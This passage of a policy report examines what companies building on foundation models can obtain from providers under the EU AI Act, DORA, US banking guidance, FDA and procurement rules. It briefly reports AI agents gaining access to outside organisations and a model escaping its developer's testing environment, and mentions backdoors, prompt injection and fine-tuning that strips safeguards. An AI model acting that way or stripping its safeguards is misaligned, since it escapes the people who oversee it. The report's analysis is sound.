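- **Secure enclaves** are protected areas of computer hardware in which an evaluator's test can run on a provider's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues say they still require all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools in general need to handle large computations more efficiently.

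Cai and colleagues' trusted-hardware test, described earlier, slowed a small model only slightly, so speed may not be a serious obstacle for simple queries. But the test only had to verify which model was running. A gradient search inside an enclave would take far more computation, and the provider would also have to check that the results leaving the enclave did not reveal the weights.

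## What EU law entitles integrators to

Providers decide what to publish in a system card and which outside evaluators to admit. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, limits that freedom. Every company that builds on a general-purpose model (the Act's term for a foundation model) has a right to certain documents from the model's provider. A company whose product counts as a high-risk AI system must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act.

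Integrators have had a right to documents since August 2025. The duty to make written agreements begins in December 2027 at the earliest, and it probably does not cover the insurer's claims assistant.

### Documents for every integrator

Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires providers to prepare documents for integrators and keep them up to date. *Annex XII*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of these documents.

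| What the documents must cover | What the insurer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of product that can use the model | Check that the provider had work like claims handling in mind |
| Acceptable use policy and licence | Find out which safety tests need permission |
| Release date, distribution methods and relevant software versions | Check that the documents match the model it tested |
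| Architecture and number of parameters (essentially the weights) | Look for a similar open model to use as a proxy |
| How the model works with other software and hardware, and what integration requires | Connect the policy database and payment tool |
| Types, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Test correspondence close to the length limit |
| Type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider curated it | Decide which languages and subjects need more testing |

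The list does not include safety test results or access for testing. A provider could supply every item on it without revealing how often hostile emails succeed against the model or what its filters miss.

An insurer could still ask for more, because Article 53(1)(b) also requires the documents to give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and a known weakness to prompt injection is surely a limitation. However, the same provision protects trade secrets, and Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to record its evaluation results in a separate, fuller file, which it must give to the authorities on request. This makes it hard to argue that integrators have a right to the results themselves.

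An insurer that chooses an open-weight model may not be entitled to even the basic documents. The Act exempts providers from supplying these documents if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models. It also does not cover open-weight models whose licences restrict use too much to qualify.

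### What the Code of Practice adds

The *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its standard documentation form marks each item as intended for integrators, national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The authorities receive their items only on request, and only those they strictly need. They may ask, for example, to assess a high-risk product built on another company's model. An authority examining the insurer's product could therefore see information about the model that the insurer has never seen. This protects the provider's secrets, but the insurer might have to defend its safety tests without knowing what evidence the authority has.

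Providers that sign the Code also promise to answer integrators' requests for further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. This is probably the most useful commitment for an integrator, because it covers specific questions. The insurer could ask, for example, whether the provider's detectors for injected instructions also run on requests that arrive through its cloud host.

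Customers can request documentation from OpenAI through its web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, and from Google through its contact page, *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*. Article 53 covers any company that intends to build the model into its own AI system, so the insurer should be able to ask the provider for documentation directly, even though its contract is with the host.

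The Code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to reduce risks. An integrator may learn something about safety tests from these summaries, but it has no right to the full reports.

### Which products are high-risk, and from when

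The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. For insurance, the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not mention claims handling, so an assistant that pays vets' bills is probably not high-risk.

Suppose the insurer builds a second product on the same model that reads applicants' medical questionnaires and proposes a price for life insurance. Under the Act, this product is high-risk and the insurer is the "provider" of the AI system, with its own legal duties even though another company trained the model.

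Those duties were to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including documents for integrators |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
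| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and life insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules will cover a product already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The insurer could therefore postpone the new duties by launching its pricing tool in November 2027, but perhaps not for long. The provider may retire the model at short notice, and switching to another may well count as a significant change, though the regulation does not settle this. The Commission release *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidance on "substantial modification", a related concept used elsewhere in the Act.

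### What the integrator has to prove

For most of the listed uses, a company assesses its own product without an outside certifier. The insurer has to assemble the evidence itself and be ready to show it to an authority.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the product's life. The insurer must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must also test the product against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance over the product's life.

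| Duty | What black-box testing can show | What a supplier could add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Failures that the testers thought to look for | Failures seen in other customers' products |
| Accuracy | Error rates, overall and for each group of customers | Hints about where errors are likely |
| Consistency over time | Whether outputs differ between two rounds of tests | Notice of changes, or a fixed version |
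| Robustness | How the product handles damaged files, contradictory answers or an outage | Known triggers for worse performance |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks that work | How the provider protected its training data and what its filters miss |

Black-box testing works best for accuracy. Suppose the pricing tool puts 95% of past applicants in the correct risk class. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / *n*), or about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 applications. If only 100 of them come from applicants over 70, the margin for that group is about 4.3 points. The insurer can narrow it by adding cases, without seeing the model's internals. Schnurr also concludes that a company can, in principle, test the performance of its finished product independently.

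The insurer may need sensitive data to test for discrimination. The 2026 amendments let companies use data such as ethnicity for this purpose when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, subject to strict conditions on security and deletion. The provision also covers products that are not high-risk, so the insurer could check whether its claims assistant uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity.

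Cybersecurity is much harder to prove from a model's outputs. Article 15 lists several kinds of attack that a company must address where appropriate, including inputs designed to make a model fail and tampering with training data. Adaptive red-teaming covers such inputs but cannot rule out data tampering, which can leave a backdoor in the model. Schnurr notes that suppliers' information on robustness and security can reveal vulnerabilities that tests of the finished product would miss.

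However, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security, not proof that no backdoor exists. The insurer can present its red-teaming results along with safeguards outside the model, such as having staff approve any price far from that of similar applicants. That could reasonably satisfy an authority, but nobody can be sure yet because the standards that would define "appropriate" more precisely are late.

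The amendments confirm that products meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This would spare some companies from documenting the same measures twice, but the legal presumption of security does not show that the model resists prompt injection.

### Agreements with suppliers

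Article 25(4) is meant to give integrators the help they cannot obtain by testing. It requires the company responsible for a high-risk product and its suppliers to specify, by written agreement, the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". The help must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and enable the company to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of supplies, which makes clear that models are included. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

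The amendments also allow fines for breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The duty to have an agreement applies to both sides, so the insurer could also be fined for not having one.

"Technical access" could mean an ordinary API account, log-probabilities or supervised work with the weights, and the Act does not define it. Nor does it refer to the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose for evaluators. Schnurr's answer is that each request must be necessary for a specific legal duty. On that reading, the insurer could justify several of the requests discussed earlier:

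- notice of every model change, because Article 15 requires consistent performance
- permission to run prompt-injection tests, because it also requires cybersecurity
- the error rates of the provider's filters, because Article 9 requires the insurer to estimate risks

It would struggle to justify a request for the weights, since it can measure accuracy and run strong attacks without them.

A good agreement would also cover logs and incidents. High-risk products must record events automatically, but Schnurr points out that a company using a model through an API typically cannot see the supplier's logs. The Act's rules on investigating serious incidents do not separately require suppliers to help, so the insurer can count on their cooperation only if Article 25(4) covers it. The insurer would also want prompt notice if the same model caused another customer's product to fail.

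Article 25(2) does mention testing, and applies when a company turns somebody else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to price life insurance. The original supplier must then provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", where these are relevant to compliance. A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

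An insurer that builds on a bare model would normally rely on Article 25(4), which has no list like the one in Article 25(2). It could still cite Article 25(2) in negotiations as an example of what lawmakers regard as reasonable access.

### Passing information along the chain

The insurer buys its model through a cloud host, but Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the company behind the high-risk product and its suppliers. Schnurr considers two ways to organise the flow of information. The insurer could make a separate agreement with every company involved, including the model's provider, or a single agreement with the host, which would obtain what it needs from the provider under their own contract.

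Schnurr prefers the chain of contracts because a company cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it does not know about. For instance, an assistant might call an outside search service while it is running, and the owner of that service might never learn that a high-risk product was using it. The weakness of this approach is that the Act contains little about the contracts further up the chain. If the host never secured a right to the provider's filter error rates, it has no such right to pass on.

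Schnurr suggests that suppliers could publish general facts, share test procedures under confidentiality agreements, and disclose the most sensitive material, such as vulnerabilities, only to an authority or a trusted third party. The third party could be an independent auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) does not by itself provide a legal basis for these indirect channels, because suppliers owe the information to the company that makes the product.

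### Whether suppliers can opt out

Schnurr also wants suppliers to be able to rule out high-risk use in their terms. A supplier that did so would have no duties under Article 25(4), unless its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew of and accepted such use. Schnurr argues that suppliers facing vague or excessive duties might otherwise stop serving high-risk products, including useful medical ones.

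The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that these companies bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models and would benefit from an opt-out, while Booking.com presumably buys more models than it sells.

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) argues that the more control a company has over how an AI system works, the more responsibility it should bear for preventing harm. Model developers choose the training data, build in the safety mechanisms, and can foresee many of the general risks. In Teichmann's view, they should therefore have duties for safety and transparency, while integrators manage the risks of their particular product. By this reasoning, the company that trained the model should have to provide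 evidence about possible backdoors, since its customers cannot obtain that evidence themselves.

Annex XII does not require benchmark results, known risks or failure modes, so Teichmann is too optimistic in expecting integrators to receive a standard summary of them.

The two positions are close when the supply is a foundation model, because Schnurr proposes that an integrator should be able to ask for more when a supply has more influence on the product's risks, and few supplies have as much influence as the model. The main disagreement is over the opt-out. The 2026 amendments, adopted after Schnurr's paper, weaken the case for one, because lawmakers rewrote both provisions in the same regulation and kept an opt-out in Article 25(2) without adding one to Article 25(4).

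An integrator may gain little from winning that argument, because a provider can still refuse to sell its model for high-risk uses. The insurer would then have to find another model. Before building, it should check whether the provider's terms prohibit its intended use or only set conditions on it, as Anthropic's terms do for insurance claims.

### Contract templates

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but does not appear to have done so yet. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25.

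In the meantime, SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) offers private sample terms, including one on third-party suppliers. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public authorities that buy AI systems, so they do not cover an insurer's contract with a model provider.

An insurer negotiating before December 2027 has no legal right to an agreement under Article 25(4). Asking for one anyway would be sensible, since a contract signed now may still be in force when the duty begins.

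### When fine-tuning makes an integrator a model provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model enough becomes the provider of a new one and takes on duties under Article 53. Teichmann calls the boundary one of the Act's most significant grey areas. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a company as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

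Few integrators will come close to the threshold. Suppose the original developer trained an open-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, and the insurer fine-tunes it on 100,000 past claims of 5,500 tokens each, or 550 million tokens in all. Computing power per token is roughly the same for both, so the insurer uses about 1/27,000 of the original amount, while the threshold is one-third. A company that did cross it would have to document only its own changes and could rely on the original provider's documents for the rest.

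Computing power is a poor measure of risk, though. Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed only ten training examples to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. After a modification like that, the original developer would still be the model's legal provider, even though its documentation and tests covered a model that behaved very differently. The insurer remains responsible for its high-risk product whether or not it fine-tunes the model.

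### Complaints and enforcement

An integrator that does not receive the documents it is due can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the integrator must sign and email a completed form. It must identify the provider and explain which rule the provider has broken and how. It can attach its own evidence, such as an unanswered request for information about training data. Article 89 sets no deadline for a decision.

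The channel covers only the duties of general-purpose model providers in Articles 53 to 55. If a supplier refuses to agree on technical access under Article 25(4), the insurer would have to go to a national authority instead. The AI Office supervises many AI systems built by the model's own developer, but national authorities generally supervise products built on another company's model.

National enforcement is behind schedule. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

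The Commission has moved faster. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

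In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor their models' use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links the requests to two incidents in which the companies' AI agents gained access to outside organisations. The companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its developer's testing environment.

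These requests concern the providers' own conduct, and none is known to have begun with an integrator's complaint. No fine against a model provider is known either. The AI Office also has limited capacity to examine models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An insurer in a dispute over missing documents may therefore wait some time for help, and should ask the provider for them in writing now so it has a record to attach to a complaint.

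## What financial, medical and procurement rules expect

Financial regulation covers the claims assistant whether or not the product is high-risk, while the AI Act's duty to agree on technical access probably does not. Bank supervisors were also dealing with models that buyers could not inspect well before anyone sold access to a language model, because banks were buying credit scores and fraud detectors from companies that would not show them the code.

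### Vendor models in US banking

For fifteen years the main American text was SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. Under this guidance, banks were expected to validate every model, including those they bought. Validation meant assessing the model's design, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

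An attachment to the letter addressed vendor models whose code may be withheld. Banks were to ask the vendor for its test results, the model's known limitations and evidence of how it developed the model. If they could not see the code, they were to rely more on *sensitivity analysis* (changing one input and watching the output) and *benchmarking* (comparing the model with an alternative). They also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model.

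An insurer can do sensitivity analysis and benchmarking with black-box access. Changing only the postcode on a claim, as described earlier, is a form of sensitivity analysis. For benchmarking, the insurer could run 2,000 past claims through its assistant and another provider's model, and have staff review the disagreements. Suppose each model gets 40 claims wrong, and both give the same wrong answer on 20 of those. The models then disagree on 40 claims, and staff reviewing them would find 20 of the assistant's errors but miss the 20 it shares with the other model. Comparing the answers with the known outcomes of past claims would expose the shared errors, which is why the guidance also called for outcomes analysis.

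When a bank could not use the normal validation tools, the Federal Reserve expected senior managers to know about the gap and compensate for it, for example by restricting the model's use or adjusting its outputs. A payment limit enforced outside the model is one such control.

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other texts they rescinded, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still applies the same principles to vendor models. It describes sound practice as understanding the model's design, development data and performance, monitoring whether it stays accurate, and documenting any customisation. Its short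 section on vendors no longer lists the evidence a bank should demand from them.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from managing model risk poorly.

### Generative AI and the gap in the guidance

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. The exclusion may matter little for a tool that only drafts letters, because SR 11-7 covered only models with quantitative outputs, but it matters more for an assistant that decides how much to pay.

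The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use by its consequences and by how much authority the bank hands over. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. By that reasoning, how much testing the insurer does should depend more on its payment tool than on which model it rents.

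According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may adapt model-risk principles to systems whose answers vary between runs or that suppliers update continuously. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank may also document a system's permitted uses again after a material change, but it can do so only if it learns of the change.

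None of this entitles a bank to anything from its supplier, or even places a firm duty on the bank. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, have their own guide to the questions and documents that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). More federal work is likely, since the agencies plan a request for information on generative and agentic AI, as CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports.

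### When a bank's supplier refuses

US guidance on third-party relationships covers suppliers of every kind, so it applies to a rented language model even though the model-risk guidance does not. The OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), issued with the other federal bank regulators, addresses cases where a supplier will not allow site visits or share what a bank asks for. The bank should then record what it could not find out, assess the resulting risk, and look for other information, add controls or consider another supplier.

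The agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026 that is less demanding for both sides. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a bank could decide that other factors make up for the missing visits or information, and that examiners would consider its "reasonable judgment". The proposal also omits the 2023 list of matters to consider when negotiating a contract. Banks would still be responsible for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The 2023 text stays in place until the agencies finish the replacement, and they are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance to December 16* (2026).

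This flexibility weakens an integrator's bargaining position, particularly with a provider that has thousands of other customers. If a bank may accept something else instead of filter error rates, it cannot tell its supplier that it must obtain them.

US insurers answer mainly to state regulators, and these rules do not bind them. Many states have adopted a model bulletin on AI that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners published in December 2023. Under it, regulators expect insurers to do due diligence on AI suppliers and, "where appropriate and available", to secure audit rights or audit reports in their contracts. An insurer whose supplier refuses both can therefore say that neither was available, but it still has to show the regulator how it controls the risk.

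### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its model-risk principles for banks in SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. Under these principles, a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor has validated its model to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions suit the bank's business, and validate its use of the product with its own results. The definition of a model includes models with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that the American definition would not.

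The first of these expectations is hard to meet for a foundation model. A provider can show that it tested a model for coding errors and dangerous knowledge, but it has not validated the model for approving mortgages. The bank has to do most of that validation itself, and restrict how it uses the model where it can't. SS1/23 does not apply to insurers, but their suppliers come under the same regulator's SS2/21 on outsourcing, which expects access and audit rights in material contracts.

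Singapore's new guidelines cover insurers directly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution is accountable for the AI in its services even when someone else developed or operates it.

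The oversight and risk management requirements start on 7 October 2027, and the controls over the AI life cycle on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. In the November 2025 draft, those controls included testing, monitoring, change management and third-party risk, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*), so an insurer whose assistant can order payments should expect more detailed rules.

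The guidelines build partly on MAS's 2024 review of large banks. Some of those banks tested models they had bought more heavily, on varied data and scenarios, because they knew little about how the supplier had built them. MAS called this compensatory testing. Some banks had also negotiated audit rights, performance guarantees and notice before a supplier added AI to an existing product.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

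An insurer's strongest rights come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025 and, unlike the American guidance, is binding law. It covers banks, insurers (except the smallest) and other financial firms that buy digital services, and it defines those services broadly enough to include access to a model through an API.

Article 30 lists what the contract must contain. Every contract needs a description of the service, the locations of data processing, service levels, help with incidents and termination rights. If the service supports a *critical or important function*, one whose disruption would seriously damage the firm's finances or the continuity of its services, the supplier has to accept more:

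- unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the insurer, an auditor it appoints, and its supervisor
- notice of developments that could materially affect the supplier's ability to meet the agreed service levels
- cooperation in *threat-led penetration testing*, in which testers attack live systems using methods that real attackers are known to use
- a transition period long enough for the insurer to move elsewhere if the contract ends

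Paying claims is central to an insurer's business, so an assistant that handles most claims probably supports a critical or important function, while a pilot that drafts replies for one branch may not. The insurer has to assess this itself and defend its conclusion to its supervisor.

"Unrestricted" access under Article 30 of DORA probably does not mean white-box access. DORA is about keeping services secure and running, so an auditor would look at data centres, security procedures, incident records and contingency plans. Article 30 does not mention weights, gradients or training data. An insurer could ask an auditor to check how the provider controls model updates, since these affect whether the service performs as agreed, but it would find it much harder to justify running a gradient search.

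The duty to give notice has a similar gap. A contract might promise that the API will be available 99.9% of the time. If a model update then raises the assistant's error rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, the assistant makes 300 more mistakes per 100,000 claims. But the API stays up, so the provider has met its service level and may not have to notify the insurer. The insurer can close this gap by defining the service in the contract as a named snapshot and treating any change to the model, its filters or its image encoder as a change to the service.

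Penetration testing could help with the permission problem integrators face under ordinary terms. If a supervisor selects the insurer for a threat-led test, the test could reasonably include hostile emails to the claims assistant, and the provider would have to cooperate. But supervisors require these tests only of selected firms, normally every three years. DORA also requires firms to test their own systems more routinely, but this does not give them general permission to attack a supplier's model.

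#### What happens if the supplier refuses

DORA gives suppliers less room to refuse than the US guidance does. The parties may agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, as it easily could when thousands of companies share the same machines. Several financial firms can share one audit, or a firm can use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773, a firm cannot rely on those reports alone indefinitely for critical or important functions. If a supplier rejects the mandatory terms altogether, the firm's only lawful choices are to find another supplier or keep the model out of critical work.

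Buying through a cloud host complicates this. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532, subcontractors that support a critical service have to grant the same access and audit rights as the main supplier. This seems to provide the rights over upstream companies that the AI Act does not. However, a provider may only license its weights to the host, which then runs the model itself. The host could argue that the provider supplies no service and so is not a subcontractor. The insurer would then have audit rights over the company that runs the model but not the one that trained it. The insurer should settle in its contract with the host whether the provider counts as a subcontractor.

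Supervisors can also examine the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These examinations help the insurer only indirectly, because it has no right to receive the supervisors' findings.

In addition to DORA, an August 2025 opinion from EIOPA covers how insurers should govern AI that is not high-risk under the AI Act. Under the opinion, insurers remain responsible for AI systems they buy and should seek the information they need through contracts, audits or their own testing.

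### Medical devices

Medical regulators are stricter about unexplained software because a fault can injure a patient. In the United States, a company that used someone else's foundation model to build a tool that reads X-rays and drafts diagnoses would normally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the tool. As the device's maker, the company has to supply the evidence.

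The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) was written for products such as operating systems, but integrators of foundation models face the same problem. A device maker that uses someone else's software gives up control over its development but remains responsible for the device's safety. For higher-risk devices, the FDA wants assurance that the supplier developed the software properly, and recommends auditing the supplier's methods. If no audit is possible and serious risks remain after the maker has done what it can to reduce them, the software may not be suitable for the device. The financial guidance is less clear that some products should not use a component that nobody outside the supplier can examine.

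In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also asks makers who use a pre-trained model to identify the data it was trained on and explain how they obtained the model. Few makers could fully identify the training data of a leading closed model from its system card or the EU documents for integrators.

Updates are an even bigger problem. A device maker generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA can approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes each planned change, how the maker will test it, and what its effects might be. The X-ray company could use such a plan to retrain its own classifier on new scans every six months, but it would struggle to write one for updates to the foundation model, because only the provider knows what will change and when.

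A device maker therefore needs a fixed model version for years. OpenAI gives six months' notice before retiring a model, which might be enough time to test a replacement but perhaps not to obtain a new clearance as well. An open-weight model on the maker's own servers avoids this problem, so a medical company has a stronger reason to choose one than an insurer does.

### Government purchasing

US federal agencies buy AI on a scale that could give them unusual bargaining power, yet they can meet their testing rules with fairly shallow access. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. An agency that cannot see the code, model or data must test in other ways, such as querying the service and observing its outputs, or sending test data to the vendor and getting results back. The second method is weaker because the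 vendor sees the test in advance and runs it itself.

A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to write continuing testing and monitoring into contracts, and to have vendors notify them before adding AI features. In December 2025 the budget office added documentation rules for language models in M-26-04. Agencies should obtain at least the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They can ask for more detail on training and evaluations when the use justifies it. The executive order behind these rules tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights.

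A private company can copy this list into its own tenders, but much of the information it covers is already public for leading models. The term requiring notice of new features is more valuable.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance that any company can use. It recommends policies for third-party software and data, contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems, and regular monitoring of pre-trained models. It also warns that the developer's measures of risk may not match those of the company using the system. With the claims assistant, for example, the provider may count harmful answers while the insurer counts wrong payments. The framework gives customers no rights, but they can cite it in negotiations as a neutral standard.

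### State documentation duties

Some American states require developers to share information. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. Integrators can read the summary, but it is only high-level.

California's privacy regulations, in effect since the same date, are closer to what an integrator needs. A business that trains automated decision-making technology on personal information and supplies it to another business for significant decisions must give the customer any facts it has that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. Significant decisions include lending, hiring and healthcare, but not insurance claims. It is unclear how far the duty applies when the business supplies a general-purpose model that the customer turns into a decision tool.

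Colorado's more ambitious 2024 AI law would have required developers of high-risk systems, including those used in insurance decisions, to give deployers evaluation results, known limitations and descriptions of training data. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026 and kept debating whether to rewrite it, so an integrator should check the current text before relying on it.

### The regimes compared

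| Regime | Documents | Testing | Notice of changes | Audit by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, 2026 (excludes generative AI) | Enough to understand design, development data and performance | Bank validates and monitors the model | No specific right | Outsiders may do the validation |
| US third-party guidance, 2023 | Due diligence material, with gaps recorded | Bank monitors the supplier | Left to the contract | Bank may use outside reports |
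| UK SS1/23 | Evidence that the vendor's validation meets the bank's standards | Bank validates its own use | No specific right | Possible, but the bank stays responsible |
| EU DORA | Service description, data locations, service levels | Security testing, with supplier cooperation in some live attack tests | Developments that could materially affect service levels | Yes, for critical or important functions; firms can share audits |
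| Singapore guidelines, from 2027 | In proportion to risk | In proportion to risk | Institution manages changes | Some banks have negotiated it |
| US insurance bulletin | Due diligence on the supplier | Insurer tests and validates | Left to the contract | Audit rights or reports, where available |
| FDA | Evidence of how the supplier developed the software | Maker tests the whole device | Maker controls versions and plans changes | Recommended for higher-risk devices |
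| US federal purchasing | Usage policy, model, system or data card, user guidance | Agency tests, by queries if necessary | Before new AI features | No general requirement |

No regime in the table routinely gives customers a model's weights, log-probabilities or gradients. Most make the customer responsible for testing and assume the customer will work from outputs and documents. DORA gives the strongest audit rights, while the FDA comes closest to ruling out a component for lack of evidence.

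### What customers obtain in practice

Contractual rights depend on bargaining power, and supervisors have found that banks often lack it. US regulators acknowledged when proposing their new guidance in September that *core providers*, the companies that run banks' central account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). The OCC had already asked small banks about such difficulties in its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025). These banks have used the same kinds of supplier for decades, under guidance that told them to negotiate audit rights, so an insurer renting a model from a much larger technology company can't assume it will do better.

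There is less direct evidence on AI. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, including insurers. Third parties supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. While 34% of firms reported a complete understanding of the AI they used, 46% reported only a partial one, which the report linked largely to third-party models. The survey did not cover how many firms had requested more information and been refused, so the results don't distinguish these firms from those that never asked.

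Large cloud hosts offer financial customers contract addenda written for DORA, which suggests that a binding rule with named clauses secures contract terms that guidance does not. An insurer still has to check whether the addendum covers other companies' models or only the host's own services. The ordinary API terms described earlier give customers much less.

Banks and regulators are considering shared assessments as a way around banks' weak bargaining power with suppliers. The US deposit insurer, the FDIC, wants an independent body to help certify whether bank suppliers meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report on an industry roundtable, also calls on regulators to support certification. It discusses holding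 vendors to account through the Bank Service Company Act, which lets regulators examine some bank suppliers directly.

A certificate's value to an integrator would depend on what the certifier examined. If the certifier checked only the supplier's finances and data security, the insurer would learn nothing about whether a hostile email can trigger a payment.
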